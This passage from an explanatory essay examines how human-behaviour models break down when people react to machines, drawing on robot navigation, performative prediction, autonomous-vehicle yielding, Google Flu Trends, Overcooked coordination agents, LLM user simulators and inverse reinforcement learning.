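How much cooperation helps depends on how readily the people in the test give way. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, report that an earlier cooperative planner had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17 percent of runs among recorded pedestrians, though an unsafe run did not necessarily involve a collision. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, which had also had no collisions in its developers' tests, was unsafe in 17 percent too. Trautman and Patel blame simulated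 people who give way too easily. But recorded pedestrians can't step aside for the robot at all, because it wasn't there when they were recorded, so the true figure for a real crowd may lie between the two results.

Stopping isn't always safe either. Roboticists call a robot passively safe if it is at rest whenever a collision happens. A stricter standard also forbids it from stopping where others can't avoid it. The Cruise car that braked midway through its left turn may have met the first standard, but it was in the path of an oncoming driver.

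A planner built on the assumption that people will make room still relies on a prediction of how they will respond to the robot. Fisac and colleagues did not rely on any cooperation, which is safer but brings back the freezing problem in a crowd. Google's car in Mountain View was relying on cooperation when it pulled out in front of the bus.

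## What if people change their behaviour because of the machine?

Recordings made before a robot arrived show people reacting only to each other. Huang and colleagues point out that people react differently to a robot. Recordings with the robot present are better, but they only show how people responded to the way it moved at the time. If engineers then widen its safety margin, the robot will slow down earlier and pass further away, and people may take different paths in response.

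Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift, a shift caused by the system's own behaviour. A model can adapt to outside changes, such as people walking faster, by using recent data. Endogenous shifts are harder to adapt to because each correction to the model changes how the robot moves, which can cause another shift.

### Predictions that change what they predict

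*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general problem of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, which it calls performative. For instance, if a bank expects a customer to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest expected loss on a fixed distribution of data, D. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the latest:

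new θ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(old θ)

If repeating this step no longer changes θ, the model is performatively stable. It then gives the best available forecast of the behaviour it causes.

Retraining may never reach a point where the forecast matches how people respond to it. For example, an app might forecast the chance that a road will be busy. If the forecast is at least 50 percent, every driver avoids the road and it stays empty. If it is lower, they all take the road and it fills up. Retraining will switch the forecast between 0 and 100 percent forever.

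Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if behaviour depends weakly enough on the model:

ε < γ / L

The number ε limits how much behaviour can shift in response to the model. When the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount. The distance moved is the average distance that outcomes would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The paper writes β for L, but this β is unrelated to model confidence. γ is the smallest curvature of the loss, so when γ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If εL/γ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

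Suppose a robot keeps a buffer of r metres around each predicted path. After each round, engineers measure the deviation from the forecast and reset r to that value. If they score the buffer by squared error, γ/L is 1 and ε is the size of the slope in the first column.

| How far people deviate (m) | First buffer (m) | Buffer after each reset (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.5r | 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, approaching 0.80 |
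| 0.4 + 1.2r | 0 | 0.40, 0.88, 1.46, 2.15, growing without limit |
| 1.2 − 0.5r | 2.00 | 0.20, 1.10, 0.65, 0.88, approaching 0.80 |

With a slope of 1.2, people always deviate by more than the buffer, however large it is. With a slope of 0.5, the buffer eventually settles, but it is too small at every step until then. For example, when the buffer is 0.4 metres, people deviate by 0.6 metres.

In the last row, people swerve more when the robot passes close to them. The engineers start with a cautious buffer of 2 metres, see people swerve by only 0.2 metres and cut the buffer to match. People then swerve by 1.1 metres. The process eventually settles, but the robot could hit someone first.

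A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. If a car's software predicts that pedestrians will always step out, the car will stop for all of them, and they may well learn to step out. The forecast would then be accurate and retraining wouldn't change it, but the car would hardly move. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which retraining settles on the worst possible model. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and the best models are close together when ε is small compared with γ.

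### Simulated reactions

The method from Huang and colleagues simulates people's reactions before the robot moves. It first plans a path as if its forecasts were exact. It then simulates the crowd several times with the robot following that path, measures how far the forecasts miss the simulated people, and uses conformal prediction to turn the errors into radii. It plans again with those radii and repeats the cycle, three times in the main tests. The radii can therefore grow when the robot is about to pass through a group and shrink afterwards.

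In a test with ten simulated people, their paths over the next 1.25 seconds stayed inside the new method's regions 93 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the old method, whose radii the team had calibrated in advance on a crowd without a robot. Both figures exceeded the 75 percent that the settings required. The robot completed 98 of 100 trips without a collision using the new method and 99 using the old one, so the better coverage didn't make it measurably safer.

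The method's formal limit on collisions rules nothing out in this test, because it exceeds 100 percent. It adds up a permitted miss rate of 5 percent for each of ten people at each of five time steps, which comes to 250 percent. The limit also applies only once the plan and the simulated reactions have stopped changing. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) object that nothing guarantees they will stop.

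A more basic problem is that the simulator also relies on a model of people. Its simulated people follow a rule called ORCA, under which everybody steers to avoid everybody else, and so did the people in the test. Huang and colleagues think this is why one cycle of simulation worked about as well as ten, and they expect real people to be harder. If real people stop to stare at the robot or block its way, radii calibrated on ORCA will be wrong for much the same reason as the original forecasts.

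### Observed reactions

Engineers can instead run the robot, record what happens, recalibrate and run it again. Binny and Dixit tested this with simulated vehicles that plan their paths around each other. They show that the process settles if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One is how much everyone's movements change when the buffers change, and the other is how much the calibrated buffers change when the movements do. This product corresponds to the slope in the table.

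With two vehicles, the results resembled the table's last row. The first calibration used drives without any buffer, and 42.5 percent of those runs ended in a collision, so nobody could run this round among real people. It produced buffers so wide that the forecasts missed only 0.2 percent of the time, although the target allowed 15 percent. Recalibrating on those cautious drives made the buffers too narrow. Misses rose to 16.6 percent, and collisions rose from none to 6.5 percent of runs. Two rounds later, collisions had fallen to 0.5 percent.

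With three vehicles, a single calibration failed in the opposite direction, missing 40.4 percent of the time against a target of at most 10 percent. So engineers can't assume that ignoring reactions will always make a robot too bold, or always too timid.

Binny and Dixit report that their approach improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent in relative terms. With three vehicles, the share of runs that reached the goal in time and without a collision rose from 88.5 to 97.0 percent. But the version that achieved this also retrained the predictor in every round. Recalibration alone reached 87.5 percent, and its buffers began to change again when the team ran more rounds. With two vehicles, recalibration alone reached 96.5 percent, close to the 97.0 percent achieved with retraining.

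To keep the process steady, Binny and Dixit move each buffer only 80 or 90 percent of the way to its new value. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar remedy for retraining in general, which is to slow the pace and prevent large jumps. Smaller steps help when engineers overcorrect. If people deviate by 3 − 1.2r metres when the buffer is r metres, resetting it fully each time makes it swing more and more widely, but moving it halfway soon brings it to about 1.36 metres. Smaller steps can't help if people always deviate by more than the buffer, as in the table's second row.

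Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want each round to be safe, not just the last. They add an allowance for how people might react to the change of buffer itself:

new r = q + κ·|new r − old r|

Here q is the distance within which a chosen share of people, such as 90 percent, stayed of their predicted paths under the old plan. The number κ is the most that this distance can grow for each metre by which the buffer changes. When the buffer shrinks, the solution is

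new r = (q + κ·old r) / (1 + κ)

In the last row of the table, with κ at 0.5, the first reset then takes the buffer from 2 metres to 0.8 instead of 0.2. People respond by deviating 0.8 metres, so the buffer is just large enough. The drawback is that the buffer also shrinks more slowly when people react harmlessly. For the people in the first row, it goes from 2 metres to 1.60, 1.33 and 1.16. Plain resets would take it to 1.40, 1.10 and 0.95, and would also be safe.

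The team tested the method in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from a car, but the forecasts ignore this reaction. The buffer settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the 90 percent target. With plain recalibration, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before it recovered. In a second test, with small drones, even the methods that ignored reactions had no collisions, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

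The method needs a starting buffer that is already safe and a value for κ. The proof that the buffer settles also requires κ to be below one third. These are demanding conditions on a street, because people's decisions can change abruptly. If a car approaches slightly more slowly, a pedestrian who was going to wait may decide to cross, and three seconds later they could be 4 metres from where they would have been. Small differences can also build up, and at 5 percent per time step they grow more than elevenfold over the 50 steps in the car test. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let engineers estimate the strength of the reaction from data, but then the guarantee depends on people not reacting more strongly than the estimate.

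The amount of data needed is also a practical obstacle. The car test used 1,000 runs of the same encounter in each round, far more than most robots could collect before their plans changed again.

| Method | Source of the reactions | Main assumption | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A simulator | Real people react like the simulated ones | Once the plan and simulated reactions stop changing |
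| Binny and Dixit | Repeated runs | Reactions are weak enough for the process to settle | Once the buffers stop changing |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Repeated runs | Engineers know a limit on the reactions and a safe first buffer | In every round |

### Does this person respond to the robot at all?

A buffer calibrated on many encounters may not suit the driver or pedestrian in front of the robot, who may be cooperative or may not have noticed it. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes software that estimates which is true of that person. Its model treats two drivers as players in a game. The leader chooses a path expecting the other driver to adapt, and the follower adapts. The software estimates the human driver's role and β together, much as the drone's software estimated goals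 and β.

A safety monitor then uses these estimates. By default, it guards against everything the other car could physically do, and takes control from the planner when a collision could become unavoidable. If the driver behaves like a follower, the monitor stops guarding against actions a follower would rarely take, so the robot car can merge in front. If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, β falls and the monitor goes back to guarding against every physically possible action.

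Tian and colleagues tested this in a simulated roundabout, with 20 runs for each type of driver. The override rate measures how often the monitor took control.

| Simulated driver | Override rate, worst-case monitor | Override rate, new monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, holds the controls steady | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions with either monitor. When the team removed β, so that the software always relied fully on the game, 25 percent of the runs with the distracted driver ended in a collision. When they kept β but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores the robot, the monitor overrode the planner about as often as in the worst case, even though the driver was cooperating. β stayed low because the simpler model couldn't account for the driver making room, so a person's courtesy can lower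 a confidence estimate in the same way as a failure of the model.

The team also replayed 200 interactions from recorded traffic, and the new monitor restricted the robot car less than the worst-case monitor did. But humans drove both cars in those recordings, so this test can't show how drivers behave around a robot car.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) reduces the question, for people on foot, to whether a person is trying to keep away from the robot. Those who aren't are called unconcerned, and they include people who haven't seen the robot, small children, and people who think safety is the robot's job. The software calculates the best next step for a concerned person and for an unconcerned one, then compares both with what the person does.

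The robot can learn the answer quickly. The model gives half the probability to the calculated step and spreads the other half evenly over all 25 possible steps, so the calculated step has a probability of 0.52 and each of the others 0.02. If the person's step matches only one of the two calculations, that explanation becomes 26 times as likely relative to the other. Starting from even odds, its probability rises to 96 percent after a single step. But while the person is far away, both calculations may give the same step, so the robot learns nothing and may find out only when a concerned person would already be turning aside.

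Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tried this on a small wheeled robot with a person walking towards it. The robot's index of deviation from its shortest path was 62 percent higher when the person was unconcerned. The comparison appears to rest on one walk of each kind. The software also had to be given information in advance about how much the person cared about reaching the goal, saving effort and keeping their distance. Someone stepping around spilled coffee could easily look like someone avoiding the robot.

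### People who take advantage of cautious machines

Some people do notice the robot, and push in front of it because they expect it to stop. This can be a reasonable choice. Suppose a pedestrian would have to wait 2 seconds for a car to pass, and would wait up to 100 seconds to avoid a collision. If the car fails to yield with probability p, the risk of stepping out is equivalent to an average wait of 100p seconds, so stepping out is the better choice whenever p is below 2 percent. If the car always yields, stepping out is always better.

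Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, propose that the car should keep a small chance of not yielding. In their model, Sequential Chicken, the car and the pedestrian each choose whether to slow down at every step as they approach each other. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to. The threat doesn't have to be a collision, since people also dislike a vehicle coming uncomfortably close.

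In an experiment with a real vehicle, 27 people each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps that slowed them by a factor of about 3.5. The pedestrian went first in 57 percent of the recorded moments of conflict. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian had gone first and further away after one had yielded, so the 57 percent is not a natural rate.

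The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model best if they valued avoiding a collision at only 3 seconds of their time. Soni and Fox suggest that people were mainly protecting their personal space, since a real collision was practically impossible. In three of the 540 crossings, the operator on board had to make an emergency stop. The participants in those crossings all said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. These cases are few, but they are direct evidence that some people take more risks when they know a machine will stop.

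The evidence from city streets is mostly anecdotal. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who says she goes ahead of Waymo cars at stop signs out of turn because she knows they will stop. In 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*, two men stopped a car by standing in front of it while they asked the passenger for her phone number. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that such behaviour will spread because a car that always brakes removes the danger that makes people wait. None of these accounts shows how common this behaviour is.

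Unfamiliar machines can also make people more careful. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a virtual-reality study set on small Korean streets, several participants crossed more cautiously because they couldn't see a driver and weren't sure the car would yield. People may well start out wary and grow bolder as they learn how the cars behave. That would be a problem for the theory of performative prediction, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that people respond to a given model in the same way however long it has been in use.

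Waymo's cars now yield less readily than they used to. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes them starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that cars which used to wait at stop signs now give priority to moving ahead. People may take advantage of the cars less as a result, but the change also makes earlier data on how people treat them less reliable. Drivers who have learned to expect a Waymo to wait may pull out in front of it and be wrong about what it will do.

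## Does the same gap appear when the model predicts something other than movement?

The same gap appears when models predict things other than movement, and how much harm it does depends on how soon someone can compare the model with real people. Health agencies can check a flu estimate within weeks. A team that trains a game-playing agent has to recruit players, and a company that tests a customer-service agent has to recruit customers or test without them. When software infers what a person wants, there may be no way to check the answer, because nobody can observe a preference directly.

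### Flu estimates from web searches

Google Flu Trends used people's web searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes its own figure about a week late, and Google Flu Trends was meant to provide an estimate sooner. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to CDC figures from 2003 to 2007. On data from the following year, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

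The model then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google revised it, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50 percent. A high correlation does not rule out this kind of error, since estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

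The model treated the link between illness and searching as fixed, so it was exposed to concept drift, a change in that link over time. People search for flu when it is in the news as well as when they are ill. By 2012, Google had also started suggesting additional search terms and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". This may well have led people with an ordinary cold to search for flu.

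Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with a rule that uses no search data and predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From 2007 to 2015, the rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, and Google Flu Trends had 0.38. This comparison favors the rule because it uses the CDC's final figures, and the CDC can revise its figures for weeks as late reports arrive from doctors. With the figures first published, the rule still did better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

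Castle (2021) argues in a reply, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, that the last-week rule works because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose flu normally accounts for 2 percent of visits and the level jumps to 5 percent. A model fitted to the old level will be 3 points too low every week until someone refits it, while the last-week rule will be 3 points too low only once. But the rule also repeats last week's random variation, which doubles the variance of the error. If cases double every week, its estimate is always half the true figure.

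Models refitted every week support Castle's view. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built one that combines past flu figures with search data and learns only from the latest two years. It can drop search terms that are no longer useful, and on average it used 14 of the 100 available. The table gives each method's root mean squared error as a multiple of the last-week rule's.

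| Method | 2009–2015 | 2011–12 season | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 3.02 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Past flu figures only, refitted weekly | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Refitting a model of past flu figures barely improved on the last-week rule, so much of ARGO's advantage probably comes from the searches. When swine flu broke out, the flu figures from earlier years made ARGO's first estimate too low. A week later, refitting had shifted weight from those figures to the searches. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found a similar benefit from Google's own estimates. Adding them to a constantly updated model of past flu reduced the average error by 16.0 to 52.7 percent, depending on how much history the model used.

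In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue that critics judged the service against a goal it wasn't designed for, since its developers meant it to supplement the official figures. Kandula and Shaman corrected its estimates each week using the latest CDC reports. Over four seasons, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.38 to 0.22, compared with 0.30 for a forecast from CDC reports alone. In 2012–13, the season of the largest overestimates, the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62, but estimates of the current week from CDC reports alone were more accurate, with an error of 0.43. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts of one to four weeks ahead lowered the average error that season from 1.04 to 0.87, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

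Refitting a model every week also can't make up for poor input data. In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) forecast flu hospital admissions a week ahead with a model refitted weekly. Adding raw data from Google Trends, a public record of search volumes, raised the national mean squared error by 54 percent. Google Trends shows a zero when too few people search for a term, and the number of zeros in the team's data rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024.

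Djorno and colleagues combined related search terms so that fewer fell below the limit, smoothed the results and removed long-term trends. With the cleaned data, the national error was 58 percent lower than without search data. That figure covers 80 weeks, and one of two statistical tests showed no clear difference. Across the states, the error fell by an average of 24 percent.

### Partners in a cooking game

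In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points together by preparing and delivering dishes. Software agents often learn such games through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) compared self-play agents with agents that had practised with a simple model trained to imitate human play. The self-play agents did very well with their copies, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the agents trained to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker.

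A self-play agent can learn to coordinate perfectly with a copy of itself but still coordinate badly with a person. For example, two cooks might have to walk around a counter, where they block each other if they go in opposite directions. Two copies of an agent that always goes clockwise never block each other. If 70 percent of people go anticlockwise, that agent will block its human partner in 70 percent of games. An agent that has learned people's usual direction will do so in 30 percent, and one that first watches which way its partner goes can avoid nearly all blocking. Carroll and colleagues report that the gains in their experiment came from this kind of adapting.

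Another experiment used a planning algorithm, which works out its moves from a human model instead of learning them through practice. The human model helped only when it was exactly the model that the planner's partner was following. A roughly accurate model may therefore be of little use to a planner that relies on it completely.

The learned models also leave out much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how the two cooks divided the cooking and the deliveries in recorded human games and in games played by the models. People divided the work in ways the models never did. An agent can thus score well with the model and fail with, say, a person who insists on making every delivery. The paper concludes that scores with learned human models aren't enough to compare training methods fully.

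Researchers have responded mainly by training agents with a wider range of partners. One method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses several self-play agents and adds versions saved earlier in their training, so that some partners are unskilled. The 2023 paper gives its simulated partners different preferences. For example, a partner may gain five points, lose five or get none for picking up an onion.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on the behaviour of many partners and then draws new partners from it. The model can learn from simulated partners and from small amounts of human play, and the software can favour partners that resemble the humans. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) searches such a model for partners with whom the agent does badly, and trains the agent with them.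 The search can choose only from partners that the generative model produces, and that model learned from cooperative play, so the search is less likely to find partners who sabotage the game, as an unrestricted search easily could.

Both papers report better results with human players than earlier methods achieved. The 2025 study tested its agents with 40 people in the two most complex kitchens. Each person played six rounds, with a different agent each time, so the study measures how well an agent plays with a stranger, but not whether people and agents would adjust to each other over a longer partnership.

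### Simulated customers

Developers now often use language models to play the user when testing AI agents, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. In tau-bench, a common test of this kind, an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and an automatic check compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, who together covered all 165 tasks three times. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The team then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks and scored each model's likeness to the people on the User-Sim Index.

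The index is the average of six parts, each from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how simulated and real customers behave, using measures such as the share of polite messages. Each measure gets a score of

100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a score of 7.

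The fifth part groups the tasks by difficulty and compares the agent's success rate with simulated and real customers in each group. The sixth compares the ratings the two kinds of customer gave the agent afterwards. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator. The figures for people come from comparing groups of participants with each other, so they are a realistic upper limit for a simulator.

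| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they share information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, although it may matter less to an agent than missing information does. The overall index can therefore mislead a developer who cares mainly about success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people on success rates as closely as the groups of participants matched each other, yet its overall index was only 60.3.

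Simulated customers tend to be too cooperative. They volunteer details that people leave out. When the agent makes a mistake, they usually suggest another approach, while a person might complain. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human participant gave only a name and postcode at first and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote in full sentences and finished in three.

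This makes the agent look better than it is. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people but up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. At the higher rate, the simulation misses about four in ten of the failures that occur with people. Most of the general-purpose models inflated the success rate. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower rates than the human participants did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than greater realism.

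The automatic check is a rough measure of success. Participants rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check as successful. The 63.6 percent figure therefore isn't the share of customers who got what they wanted, but the comparison between people and simulators is still fair because the same check applied to both.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Within OpenAI's series, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, less than the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. A plausible reason is that developers train these models to be clear and helpful, while real customers are often vague and impatient. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the newest models in the study. All three companies have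 since released stronger ones, and these mixed trends give little basis for predicting their scores.

Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent seen in people. But it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial was small and tested one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still help.

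The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were acting out a written request, and someone whose own flight is at stake may behave differently. The team also used GPT-5 to screen out poor conversations, and in a check it rejected 6 of the 40 that one author had judged acceptable. If it tended to reject the oddest customers, the real gap is larger than the reported one.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a related difference when they compared 2,124 conversations in which people asked an assistant for help with planning with 1,856 in which simulated users did. Except when choosing gifts, people more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. The two groups worked from different sets of tasks, 79 for people and 22 for simulated users, which could explain some of the difference.

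Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer knows not to trust the simulated result. This limits the harm from the simulator's errors and costs much less than testing everything with people, though it doesn't make the simulator more realistic.

### Goals inferred from behaviour

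Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's preferences from their actions, using a model of how preferences lead to actions. If the model is wrong, the software can infer the wrong preferences and then act on them.

Suppose someone can walk home along a street or through a park, and the park takes two minutes longer. Being in the park is worth w minutes to them, and a navigation app has to infer w from their walks. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1,

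P(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − 2)))

If w is 3, the person should choose the park on 73 percent of walks. But if they take the street out of habit on half of all walks, without considering the park, the app records them in the park on only 37 percent of walks and infers that w is 1.4. Because that is less than two minutes, the app will always recommend the street to someone who prefers the park. Recording more walks would make the estimate converge on 1.4, not 3.

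In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how accurate a human model has to be for this kind of inference to work. They found that one can construct very small errors in the human model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred preferences. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They checked these results in control tasks with simulated and human data.

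The log loss from the spill example shows how such a limit can arise. Write w* for the true preference and ŵ for the inferred one. At w*, the expected loss is above the entropy by the KL divergence. The software picks ŵ because it gives the lowest loss, but that loss can't be below the entropy, so it is lower than the loss at w* by at most the KL divergence. If the loss also curves upwards with a curvature of at least c between the two values, they can't be far apart:

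(ŵ − w*)² ≤ (2/c) · KL

In the park example, the KL divergence is 0.29 nats and the curvature is at least 0.20, so the estimate can be wrong by at most 1.7 minutes, and the actual error is 1.6 minutes.

The limit becomes very loose when the curvature is small, which happens when someone nearly always makes the same choice. A person who takes the park on 99 percent of walks has an inferred w of 6.6 minutes, and at 99.9 percent it is 8.9. The difference in behaviour is only 0.007 nats, yet it moves the estimate by 2.3 minutes, and the estimate grows without bound as the choice approaches certainty. While the park takes two minutes longer than the other route, the app recommends it under either estimate. If roadworks raised that difference to eight minutes, the app would recommend the park only under the higher estimate.

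Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a way to limit the damage in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. A person corrects a robot arm by pushing it while it works, and the robot uses the push to learn what the person cares about. It describes each path by a few features, such as the height of a cup above a table, and gives each feature a penalty weight θ. The usual update is

new θ = θ − α·(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path))

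where Φ stands for the features and α is the step size. Suppose the person pushes the cup 20 centimetres sideways to keep it away from a laptop, and it also drops by 2 centimetres. If the robot has a feature for height but none for laptops, it will learn that the person wants the cup carried lower.

The method from Bobu and colleagues makes the update smaller when the known features explain the push badly. The software compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed those features by the same amount. Here a 2-centimetre push downwards would have been enough, and the person moved the cup about ten times as far. As with the drone, the poor explanation gives a low β, so the robot hardly changes its weights. In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, the method reduced unintended learning. But the robot still has no feature for the laptop, so the person may have to push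 the cup away again next time.

A low β also requires the person to do something the model can't explain, but a wrong human model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly. With w at 1.4, the navigation app correctly predicts that the person will take the park on 37 percent of walks, so its confidence stays high. The error would show only if the routes changed. If a new gate made the park just one minute longer than the street, the app would predict 61 percent, but habit would keep the true figure at 44 percent.
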